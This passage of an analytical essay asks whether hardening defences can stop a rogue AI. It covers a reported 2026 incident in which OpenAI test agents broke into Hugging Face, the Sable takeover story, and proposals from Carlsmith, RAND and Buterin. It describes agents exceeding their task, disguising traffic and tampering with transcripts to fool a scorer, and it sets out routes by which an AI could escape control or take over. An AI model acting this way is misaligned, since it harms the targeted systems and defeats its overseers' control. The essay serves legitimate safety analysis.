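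Given the leaked passwords, the excessive privileges and the weekend delay, the incident is better evidence about a typical internet company than about the strongest defences people could build. OpenAI's description of its agents as having attacked "hardened production environments" makes the incident sound more like a defeat for good defences than it was.

### Whether the agents were rogue

The press quickly called the agents rogue, as in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Others think the word is misleading because it suggests an AI that had turned on people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He saw it as mapping out, with some caution, what it could do. OpenAI similarly attributes the attack to models trying to pass an evaluation,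 although it also calls their behaviour misaligned.

The agents had no known wish to harm Hugging Face. The test told them to use only a specified flaw in the target software, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, and even unethical, and joined because it might help the others cheat. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

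An AI can be rogue without malice. The agents acted against the wishes of their developer, OpenAI, and for a matter of days they were outside its control because nobody who could stop them understood what they were doing. They were rogue only in a limited sense, because they were still running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood. An AI that had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach would be harder to stop, even if it were no better at hacking.

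### What the record can't tell us

Most of the agents were trying to pass a test and had no known plan to gain lasting power. Their break-ins were therefore less like a takeover attempt, though the differences don't all support the same conclusion. An AI trying to survive would have more reason to hide from people. The Hugging Face agents did disguise their traffic, and some tampered with their own transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found that the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered many of the agents' actions from logs they had left on an outside sandbox. A more careful AI might have left fewer logs.

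On the other hand, these agents had help that an escaped AI would have to obtain for itself. OpenAI paid for the computing power, started the runs in large numbers and gave some agents a large enough budget to work for days. When the most active ones stopped on 12 July, they had not set up copies elsewhere to carry on the work. Outside defences might do better against an AI that also had to find money and processors, since doing so might slow it down.

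OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. In experiments after the attack, it found that restoring the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, but if they are right, the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary products would break into outside systems. The incidents are still relevant to what outside defences can do against a rogue AI, which might have no such safeguards.

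The largest gap in the list is the AI break-ins nobody has found, so the list can't be used to estimate what fraction defenders catch. It also favours attacks that cause obvious disruption. The agents at OpenAI used the software store so heavily that it broke down on 4 July, which set off one of the investigations. A single agent working slowly would not have overloaded it. Months passed between the Medicare access and the report to the government, so other cases from 2026 may still come to light.

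Even in the best-documented case, the evidence comes largely from the companies involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated their own systems, and noze notes that no independent forensic study has confirmed Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to questions about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found no case of it lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

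## Why hardening may fail against a strongly superhuman AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied heavily on leaked passwords and badly configured accounts, which people know how to fix. A strongly superhuman AI might not need such mistakes. The argument that hardening would fail against it has four premises:

1. Nobody can write a complete list of attack routes, so defenders can close in advance only those they foresee.
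2. A strongly superhuman AI can search for the remaining routes better than the defenders can.
3. Any channel through which an AI can do good can also do harm, so defenders can't close every channel without giving up the AI's benefits.
4. An AI that finds one route closed can use another that is nearly as good.

If all four are true, closing the known routes moves the attack elsewhere and barely changes whether a takeover succeeds.

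Here the routes are alternatives, and the AI needs only one of them. In the earlier example of an escaped AI, the steps formed a chain that one strong barrier could block. Much of the dispute is about which of these better describes a takeover.

### The version in the book's supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine governments requiring every DNA laboratory to check its orders, and a huge effort to secure the internet so that AIs have fewer places to hide their code.

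Yudkowsky and Soares expect both DNA synthesis controls and internet security to have gaps. If the United States regulated its own DNA laboratories, one in another country might still make a suspicious sequence for a high enough price. A simple blacklist would cover only known viruses such as smallpox, and a sufficiently clever AI might deceive a more intelligent check. Networks are also hard to secure. Foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through weaknesses in the telephone network that regulators are struggling to fix. Simple AIs could patch many superficial flaws in the internet, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the problems go much deeper, and that an AI clever enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself.

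Some of these objections apply only to half-hearted hardening. An enforced worldwide rule would in principle deal with the foreign laboratory, and spies can exploit the telephone network partly because nobody has made the effort to rebuild it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even complete success in both areas wouldn't change the outcome in the long run. A superintelligence could start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory where it could make its own DNA. They think it would most likely use a channel that nobody can anticipate today. They conclude that people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before someone creates it.

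The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that any channel for good is also a channel for harm. This is plausible, but it shows only that some harm is possible. An AI that could only suggest chess moves would have a channel for good but very little opportunity to take over. The danger grows as people let an AI do more, such as design drugs or run companies, so the claim is better understood as a trade-off than as a law. The claim also applies better to an AI that people have chosen to use than to an escaped copy, which starts with only the channels it can steal or trick people into providing.

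Yudkowsky and Soares vary in how confident they sound. On the same page, they write that hardening "probably" wouldn't help much and that it "almost surely" wouldn't work. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement to a chapter called "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". None of these phrases is an estimate of how much a serious effort would lower the odds of a takeover.

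### The story of Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the story as one possible scenario. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* summarises the plot, and *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own video version, quotes many of the details.

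A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve difficult mathematical problems. If each of its thoughts were equivalent to one English word, a human would need about 14,000 years to think them all. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the safeguards don't detect. It then influences its own training so that the weaker version Galvanic sells to the public shares its aims. Copies of this version contact one another, steal Sable's weights and pay for cloud computers with stolen cryptocurrency.

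Sable gathers money, processors and human helpers, including people who believe it is their boyfriend. It still needs people to maintain the data centres it runs on, so although it could kill everyone with a plague, it releases a virus that feels like a light cold and causes cancer a month later. People give Sable enormous computing power to search for cures, and use barely supervised AI to replace the lost labour. Sable eventually becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs humans, and everyone dies.

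For most of the story, Sable isn't a full superintelligence. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but it delays improving itself because it isn't sure that its successor would share its aims. Meanwhile, it has to hide, steal money and rent computers, so obstacles that hinder a limited rogue AI could hinder Sable too. Kraus (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Sable might fail to steal its weights if AI companies guarded them better, and might fail to start a pandemic if biology laboratories tightened their security.

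Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and gone almost straight to superintelligence. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the story weak evidence about hardening against a superintelligence, because humans have already given Sable most of what it needs by the time it becomes one.

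Kraus also finds the humans in the story unrealistically careless. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on people, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. The 2026 break-ins partly support him, since Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had attacked it. But OpenAI's decision to continue the test after early warnings resembles the carelessness in the book.

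Alexander thinks the plot is needlessly dramatic because a misaligned AI could gain control without it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, people gradually give such an AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense. Hardening against theft and viruses would hardly affect an AI that gained control this way.

### Superhuman strategies

Carlsmith gives a more guarded version of the argument in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He worries about "superhuman strategies", meaning plans for gaining power that humans could not have produced themselves or cannot recognise as dangerous while they unfold. Defenders can't block a plan in advance if they could never have thought of it, but they may still notice it happening and respond. If they also can't recognise the danger as it unfolds, monitoring fails too.

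An attacker can sometimes beat a defender who is just as clever. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender could have thought of any one method, but there are too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. Real museums still keep most of their paintings, partly because thieves are few and those who get caught go to prison. A rogue AI might make many copies of itself and not fear prison, so the museums' success is only limited reassurance.

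The problem can also begin before AI becomes strongly superhuman. Carlsmith expects AI abilities to be uneven, so a system that is ordinary in most ways might be good enough at one thing to find plans that humans would miss. The OpenAI agents' discovery of previously unknown flaws in Artifactory may be a small example.

Carlsmith lists many ways to harden the wider world, including better cybersecurity and biosecurity, resistance to manipulation by AI, protection for important infrastructure, and governments that can jointly detect and respond to an attack. He also suggests filling the economy and public debate with competent, benign actors, so that a rogue AI finds fewer easy opportunities. For instance, if honest traders have already corrected most mistakes in market prices, an AI can make less money by exploiting them.

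Carlsmith believes that making hardening work against a superintelligence would very plausibly require superhuman ability, unless defence has a large built-in advantage, as physical or mathematical limits might provide. Humans would therefore need help from AI they could trust, because an AI with aims of its own could leave gaps in the defences. He hopes people can work up to such help by using weaker, trusted AIs to develop and check stronger ones. Without it, he thinks robustly restricting a superintelligence's options looks extremely challenging, and he is sceptical of any safety plan that depends on doing so.

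Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI clever enough to secure the internet would almost surely be dangerous, whereas Carlsmith thinks people might learn to make one they can trust. All three agree on most of what hardening would require, and they reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about alignment.

It would also be hard to know whether the hardening had worked. Carlsmith recommends having a team of humans and AIs attack the defences, but the team would need to be about as capable as the AI that people fear, and would need to try its hardest. The team can't release a real pathogen. It can try some steps of an attack separately, or attack a model of the real world, but people may not know which features of the world the model has to include. Even if the defences pass a fair test, another equally capable attacker might still get through. A test with too weak an attacker is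 worse, because it can miss flaws that a stronger one would find. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, would have looked secure if AISI had tried only GPT-5.6 Sol and not its successors.

### Whether the next route is good enough

The premises about unforeseen routes show at most that some route will stay open, not that it is likely to work. Suppose an AI gets one attempt and uses the best route still open. The value of hardening then depends on how much less likely that route is to succeed than the best route that hardening closed.

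| Routes that defenders close | Chance of takeover if good routes are plentiful | Chance of takeover if good routes are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| The best one | 88% | 50% |
| The best two | 86% | 20% |
| The best three | 84% | 5% |

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the real world resembles the middle column. Nobody has shown that it does or can yet run the experiment. Defenders can't estimate an AI's chance of success on a route they have never imagined. If such a route is better than all the known ones, closing the known ones doesn't lower the AI's chance of success.

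Even the routes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest share some needs. A secret laboratory requires robots, a building, electricity, chemicals and equipment for making DNA. A religion requires followers, and its recruiters have to approach people who may report them. Both take time and probably money. If defenders make it harder to obtain money, processors and specialised equipment without a verified identity, they slow down many routes at once, including some they haven't thought of. The AI might get around this, for example by persuading a respectable person to buy things for it, but that adds another step and another person who might reveal the plan.

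Kraus makes the related objection that intelligence is not the same as power. He questions how quickly even a superintelligence could invent new weapons. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would run advanced simulations, learn all it could from existing observations, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but he still thinks the microscopic self-replicating factories in the Sable story might be hard to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

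### What "strongly superhuman" assumes

If "superintelligence" means an AI that can get around any defence, hardening fails by definition, and the argument reveals nothing about the systems that companies might actually build. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power.

An AI could be far better than the best humans at cognitive work and still lose to them. A chess program that no human can beat in a normal game would lose to a strong player if it started without its queen and both rooks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted by Kraus), a more demanding standard that comes closer to assuming the AI wins. Even so, humans would start with control of the factories, power stations and armies, and might have weaker AIs on their side.

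Hardening can increase the AI's handicap, but whether it does so enough depends on how far the AI outmatches its defenders, which the word "superhuman" doesn't specify. A defence might hold against an AI somewhat better than the best human hackers but fail against one that is far better. The claim that hardening fails is therefore much more likely to be true at some far higher level of capability than for the first superhuman system.

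### Whether progress has to be sudden

Yudkowsky and Soares separate a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, from a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Several critics think their book overlooks the systems in between. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world either. While AIs are at that stage, people can observe problems and correct them.

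Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty that countermeasures will fail depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it. She says their book hardly defends this assumption. Alexander similarly thinks the book's story is rigged in favour of a sudden jump, because Galvanic has a new technique that makes its AI, Sable, cleverer the more machines it runs on. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research likes much of the book but expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence.

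In response to an earlier version of Collier's review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. The supplement compares AIs to captive dragons, which will kill their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody can learn how fast-growing dragons behave, because none exist.

Yudkowsky's reply is sound as far as hardening is concerned. If an AI eventually becomes so capable that no defence can stop it, slower progress towards it doesn't change that. But Collier is right that speed affects how certain anyone can be about the years before. Slow progress would lengthen the middle period, giving people more chances to see a defence fail and repair it, or to decide against building the next system. The critics have shown that such a period is plausible, but not that hardening would keep working after it ends.

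### Barriers that only lower the odds

A barrier can matter even if an AI would probably get past it, because the AI has to decide whether to try. According to Carlsmith, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at 60. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If hardening lowers that chance from 70% to 50%, the AI will cooperate instead.

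The same barrier doesn't change the AI's choice if it lowers the chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 90%, or if the AI values cooperation at only 5, because then even a 6% chance is worth taking. Hardening thus affects the choice of an AI that has something to lose and faces a real risk of failure. Carlsmith thinks making a takeover harder can affect even a superintelligence's incentives, but he is more hopeful about influencing weaker AIs. An AI may also hold back only until its odds improve.

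The philosopher Will MacAskill defends partial measures more generally. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommends doing many things that each help a little, including slowing AI's self-improvement. In the same discussion, he responds to the defence that the book considers present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant, asking how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient. Another commenter asks how small measures could ever add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

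How much hardening would help against a strongly superhuman AI depends on how the measures combine. If ten measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 65% of the original risk. They could do this if each one obstructed something the AI had to do, such as get processors or stay hidden. But if each measure closed a separate route and an equally good eleventh route stayed open, together they would remove almost none of the risk.

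## Whether physical and mathematical limits hold against any AI

Some obstacles don't depend on how capable the attacker is. No AI can send a signal faster than light or run a data centre without energy. If defenders could build on limits like these, hardening would work at every level of capability, because a barrier that stops the most capable AI possible also stops every weaker one. The value of such barriers would rise and then stay high, rather than falling again as it does on the hump-shaped curve.

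RAND researchers Geist and Moon looked for fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which they describe as a preliminary framework. Their RAND colleagues Vermeer and Heitzenrater then asked which limits could support a safeguard. They chose limits from computational complexity (how many steps a problem takes), information theory (what a message can reveal) and the manipulation of the physical world.

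Any new physics a superintelligence discovered would probably do little to help it escape known physical limits. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better theories are very unlikely to overturn known laws. An AI would still need an energy industry, and its engines would face the same limits on efficiency as engines built by humans.

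But a limit protects people only if an attack would have to break it to succeed. Conservation of energy, for example, doesn't stop an AI from taking electricity from someone else's power station.

### From limits to safeguards

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four concepts from security engineering to find limits that an attack does have to cross. A primitive is a building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as a cipher. A protocol defines how primitives work together, such as the order in which two computers exchange keys and messages. Practices, such as rules about who may hold a key and when to replace it, keep the system usable in real life. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning. For example, a locked room is secure against an AI that can only send emails, but not against one that controls a robot with a drill.

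Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer a hypothesis for engineers to test, and they expect some attacks to succeed. They want to make reliable attacks so hard to carry out that the AI has to use less reliable ones, such as persuading a guard.

### Guessing a key

Encryption shows how strong such a safeguard can be. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible keys. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people gave an AI a billion computers, and each computer tested 100 billion keys a second. The AI could then try about 10^30 keys a second. Trying every key would still take about 4 × 10^39 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

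Energy is a second barrier. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that spent only this minimum on each key would need about 3 × 10^56 joules, which is more than two trillion stars like the Sun give off in their whole lives. (A computer that never erased anything could avoid this cost in principle, but it would still need the time.)

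These figures apply to guessing, and there may be better methods. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of steps, or roughly 3 × 10^38. At a billion steps a second, it would still take around 10^22 years, and sharing the work among a trillion such machines would make it only a million times faster. A 256-bit key therefore has a huge margin against this attack too. A shorter key might not be safe even from guessing, since at 10^30 guesses a second the AI could try every 128-bit key in about eleven years.

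An AI might also find a mathematical shortcut. Cryptographers have attacked the standard ciphers for decades without finding a practical one, but nobody has proved that none exists. Most mathematicians believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no quick general method of finding them. If they are right, the result holds for every possible reasoner, as reggieraye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. But *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on what AI can do, because its results are mainly about methods that must solve every case of a problem as the cases get larger. An attacker only has to break one cipher. The objection is even stronger for planning, since an AI only needs a takeover plan that works, not the best possible one.

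### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, it progresses from looking for stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add layers of protection.

| Layer | What it blocks | What could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Theft over a network | Someone carrying a device in or out |
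| Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure) | Radio signals and electrical leaks | A person inside, or a cable through the wall |
| Post-quantum encryption | Known attacks by quantum computers | New mathematics, faulty software |
| One-time pad | Any amount of computing power | A copied, reused or predictable pad |

Unlike post-quantum encryption, the one-time pad doesn't rely on a problem being hard to solve. Alice and Bob share a pad, which is a string of random letters as long as the message. Each letter of the pad determines how far Alice shifts the matching letter of the message along the alphabet, and Bob shifts it back. Suppose a rogue AI intercepts six encrypted letters. One pad would turn them into ATTACK and another into DEFEND, and both pads are equally likely. The same is true of every other six-letter message, so even with an infinitely fast computer, the AI would learn only the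 message's length.

This protection is hard to provide, because Alice and Bob need a pad as long as all the text they will ever send, must deliver it secretly in advance, and can't use any part of it twice. If they reuse part of the pad, AIvan can subtract one coded message from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves a result that depends only on the two messages.

The pad also has to be truly random. *A Survey of Entropy Failure as an Attack Surface* (Carlson, Carlson and Mumm, 2026) treats failures of randomness as openings for an attacker. Ordinary encryption keys also depend on randomness. Suppose a faulty program generates each 256-bit key from one of only 2^32 starting numbers. An attacker who knows this has about 4.3 billion keys to try, which takes little more than an hour at a million guesses a second.

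Even with perfect randomness, Bob has to read the message eventually, and an AI that has broken into his computer can read it on the screen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to break any encryption either, because they had found working passwords.

Mathematics limits the defenders too. Rice's theorem, which reggieraye also lists among the universal limits, implies that no checker can correctly tell for every program whether it has a security flaw. Defenders can avoid this problem by writing small programs that they can prove safe, but most of the world's software is large and has not been proven safe.

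### Isolation and Stuxnet

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, which Otto wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, particularly objects to RAND's claim that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. Otto thinks RAND relies on safeguards that are already failing. He points out that the malicious program Stuxnet got past an air gap, where a computer has no connection to outside networks, and says that manipulating people is enough to defeat shielding and encryption. If human attackers can do this, he sees no reason to expect the same safeguards to hold against a superintelligence.

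Stuxnet damaged equipment at an air-gapped Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It got in through a failure of the plant's practices, because people carried removable drives between computers. The physical limit still held, since no signal crossed the gap. A plant that allowed nothing in or out would have been safe from Stuxnet but hard to run, because engineers need to update software and collect data.

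The same is true of Otto's other examples. If an AI has to manipulate someone to get past a cipher, the cipher has held and forced the AI to take the riskier route, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater intended. Otto is right that this route makes present systems unsafe. But he and RAND disagree less about the limits than about how well people can guard what the limits don't cover.

### People who hold the keys

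Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", routes that bypass the security protocol. They hypothesise that persuasion is never certain to work and that an AI using it risks detection. They suggest making persuasion harder by, for example, requiring several people to approve an action or dividing a secret among them.

A secret can be divided among several people so that none of them can recover it alone. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Replacing the line with a suitable curve can raise the number of people required to three, or five. Like the one-time pad, the scheme is secure even against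 an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The number of keyholders that should be required to reveal the secret depends on how persuasive the AI is. The table gives the AI's chance of getting the secret if it approaches each keyholder once and they decide independently.

| Chance of persuading each person | One keyholder | Any three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
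| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 33% |

Requiring any three of five keyholders is much safer than relying on one if the AI is a weak persuader, but less safe if it is a strong one, because it can fail with two people and still get the secret. Requiring all five is always safer, but if each keyholder is available 95% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time, whereas at least three are available 99.9% of the time. An organisation that needs its systems every day will therefore be tempted to require only three, which a persuasive AI could defeat.

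Otto likes this part of RAND's work best. He quotes RAND's conclusion that several people in series can make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small, and says he isn't sure it's true but would be excited if it were. The conclusion holds in the table's top row if people decide independently, but they may not. If the AI invents an emergency that would convince one keyholder, the same story might convince all five, and the AI's chance of success then stays near 20% however many keyholders there are. Keyholders would be harder to fool together if they came from different organisations and checked the story through separate channels.

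A refusal can also help defenders, because the person who refuses may report the request. Even an AI that persuades 80% of people will be refused at least once in about two thirds of its attempts to persuade five keyholders. But it could approach the most gullible people first, or disguise its request so that someone who refuses sees nothing worth reporting.

Some informal evidence that people make poor guards comes from the "AI box" experiment Yudkowsky ran more than a decade ago, in which he played a superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Otto recalls that Yudkowsky often won, although some gatekeepers held out. A role-play with one gatekeeper at a time is weak evidence of how five keyholders with procedures to follow would behave. But a strongly superhuman AI is by definition far more persuasive than Yudkowsky or any other human, so the table's bottom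 row may be the relevant one.

Brains may be too unpredictable for any AI to control completely. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, so that differences too small to measure grow into large ones. They can also behave non-chaotically, and it is unclear which is typical of the whole brain. But persuasion doesn't require exact prediction. An advertiser can't tell whether a particular customer will buy, but can find out which advertisement sells more.

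### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher applies RAND's approach to power stations and robots instead of messages. He wants experts to list every scenario in which humans could never regain control of an AI, then find measures, even extremely costly ones, that would make recovery possible. Such a measure would prevent a takeover.

His first example is a requirement that robots get regular cryptographic authorisation from humans, enforced by hardware that the robot's software could not override. Suppose each robot has a chip that can check digital signatures but not create them. Every week, a station run by people signs a new permit listing the robot's serial number and an expiry date. When the permit expires, the chip cuts power to the motors. An AI that seized a fleet of robots the day after they were authorised would have six days to use them.

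The AI could spend those six days building robots without the chip. It could also steal the signing key or persuade the staff who guard it. Shorter permits would give it less time, but a fault at the signing station would then stop ordinary robots sooner, including any that hospitals rely on. Nearly every manufacturer would also have to take part, because if there were 100 million robots and 99% had the chip, an AI could still use the other million.

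Gruetzemacher's second example is a physical switch, under human control, that can quickly shut down any large power source or distribution network and that no hacker can bypass. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. The two examples support each other because an AI without robots would have to persuade a person to turn the switch back on, and robots without electricity soon stop working. But the switch covers only large-scale power, so a small copy of the AI might keep running on solar panels or a private generator. People would also have to be willing to use the switch, even though a long power cut could kill many of them.

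Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his examples assume systems which are secure today would also resist a superintelligence, which Otto disputes. He says both examples have limitations, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage the full list. He also warns that laws designed with human attackers in mind might not be strict enough against an AI, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless countries around the world adopted them.

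His proposal still has an advantage over trying to anticipate each attack. Controls on robots and energy, like identity checks on people who buy processors, would obstruct many plans at once, including unforeseen ones. The controls would have to be in place before the AI had its own machines and energy.

### The number of things to guard

Physical and mathematical limits can protect a message or a switch very well, but Otto doubts that people can protect enough messages and switches this way. He imagines an AI that kills 1% of the world's population to show its power and frightens everyone else into submission. It might use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food and water, sabotage nuclear power plants, or turn self-driving cars into weapons. He asks whether people could realistically surround all this equipment with human guards.

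The earlier table shows how large numbers weaken even a good safeguard. Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous sites, each with five keyholders who must all agree, and the AI has a 20% chance of persuading each person. It would have only a 0.03% chance of getting into any one site, but about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because few sites could be used on their own to kill 80 million people, and tens of thousands of refusals would be easy to notice. The calculation still suggests that defenders should reduce the number of sites and make the most dangerous ones much safer than the rest. Otto similarly wants fewer people to have access to weapons of mass destruction and vital infrastructure, and longer chains of people whom an AI would have to convince.

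Otto also worries that the repeated, thorough security re-evaluations RAND wants from defenders could take years, which would be too long if AI improves quickly. And an AI might invent a weapon that bypasses all the guarded equipment.

Despite these doubts, Otto doesn't reject RAND's approach. He points out that if people could stop a superintelligence at the point where it tries to do harm, they would be safe no matter who had built it. A developer's safeguards can't achieve this, because others can remove them from an openly available model. This is a good reason to protect the most dangerous equipment, even if it can't be protected completely.

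### Superhuman ability without matching power

Physical limits also restrict what an AI can gain from intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the errors in a forecast doubled every two days, an AI that measured the starting conditions a million times more accurately than humans could forecast only about 40 days further ahead, because a million is about 20 doublings. A plan that relied on predicting such a system a year ahead would fail however intelligent its author was. But an AI can often manage without a long forecast by watching what happens and adjusting its plan, as human generals and investors do.

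In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give two examples of ability that brought less power than one might expect. The first is automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems being tested. The second is biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skills as well as knowledge.

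A rogue AI would need materials and equipment as much as a terrorist would, so controls on them should keep some value at any level of capability. The flaw-finding tools are a weaker precedent because they do one job, whereas a rogue AI could find a flaw, exploit it and decide what to do next. Kapoor and Narayanan write mainly about people misusing AI, and they admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Attackers can also adopt a new tool at once, while a hospital or a small government agency may take years. Access to the same tools therefore protects only defenders with the staff and money to use them.

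## Whether defenders with AI of their own can keep up

The hump-shaped curve is based on defenders whose abilities stay fixed, but their AI will improve too. An AI that could break into any bank today might fail against banks that had spent years using similar AIs to find and fix their security flaws. If so, the outcome depends less on how capable the rogue AI is than on how far ahead it is of the defenders' AI. Hardening could then still work against AIs that would look unstoppable today, as long as the gap stayed small.

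People usually measure how far defenders' AI lags behind a rogue AI in months, but the same lag can mean very different gaps in ability. If AI capability were a single number that doubled every year, defenders who were six months behind would have about 71% of the rogue AI's capability. If it doubled every month, they would have less than 2%. So a lag that hardly matters while progress is slow could become fatal once AIs speed up AI research.

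### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the case for defenders in detail. It responds to the ending of *AI 2027* in which the United States races China and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. Consensus-1 fills the world with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then activates them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

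Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the scenario does, but he accepts its dates for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, although medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He asks what would happen if both sides had such technology.

Buterin would combine several measures against pathogens. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne diseases to a quarter. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it to a third, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it to two thirds. If these effects multiply, together they would cut the spread to one eighteenth. A measles patient infects about 15 other people when nobody is immune, so the measures would lower that to 0.8 and the outbreak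 would shrink. Buterin also wants sensors that can detect unknown viruses in the environment, which would make it hard for a weapon to spread unnoticed.

These figures are rough and depend heavily on how many people adopt the measures. If the air improved only in places that account for half of all infections, the whole package would reduce spread by a factor of about 7 instead of 18, and each measles patient would still infect two people. An AI could also design a pathogen that is more contagious than measles or that the tests miss. Viliam, a commenter on LessWrong, adds that an AI could poison the water and send out drones at the same time.

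Buterin argues that defence against hacking wins in the long run. If only the attacker has an AI that is superb at finding bugs, the attacker will find many, but developers who have one too can run it on every program before release and fix what it finds. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software, and where people struggle to specify what a program should do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He admits that many security experts are less optimistic. His evidence includes a falling trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is a weak basis for a forecast. His stronger point is that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be less powerful than it is in the scenario.

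To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to get information from many sources and to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser that is only slightly less capable. Getting such advisers to everyone would be slow, but he thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key people at companies first.

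For this to work, local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, including protection against pathogens and drones. Consensus-1 must also be unable to switch off every country's defences at once by hacking them, or to convince everyone that they don't need any. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, because governments might build their own systems or all rely on one supplier.

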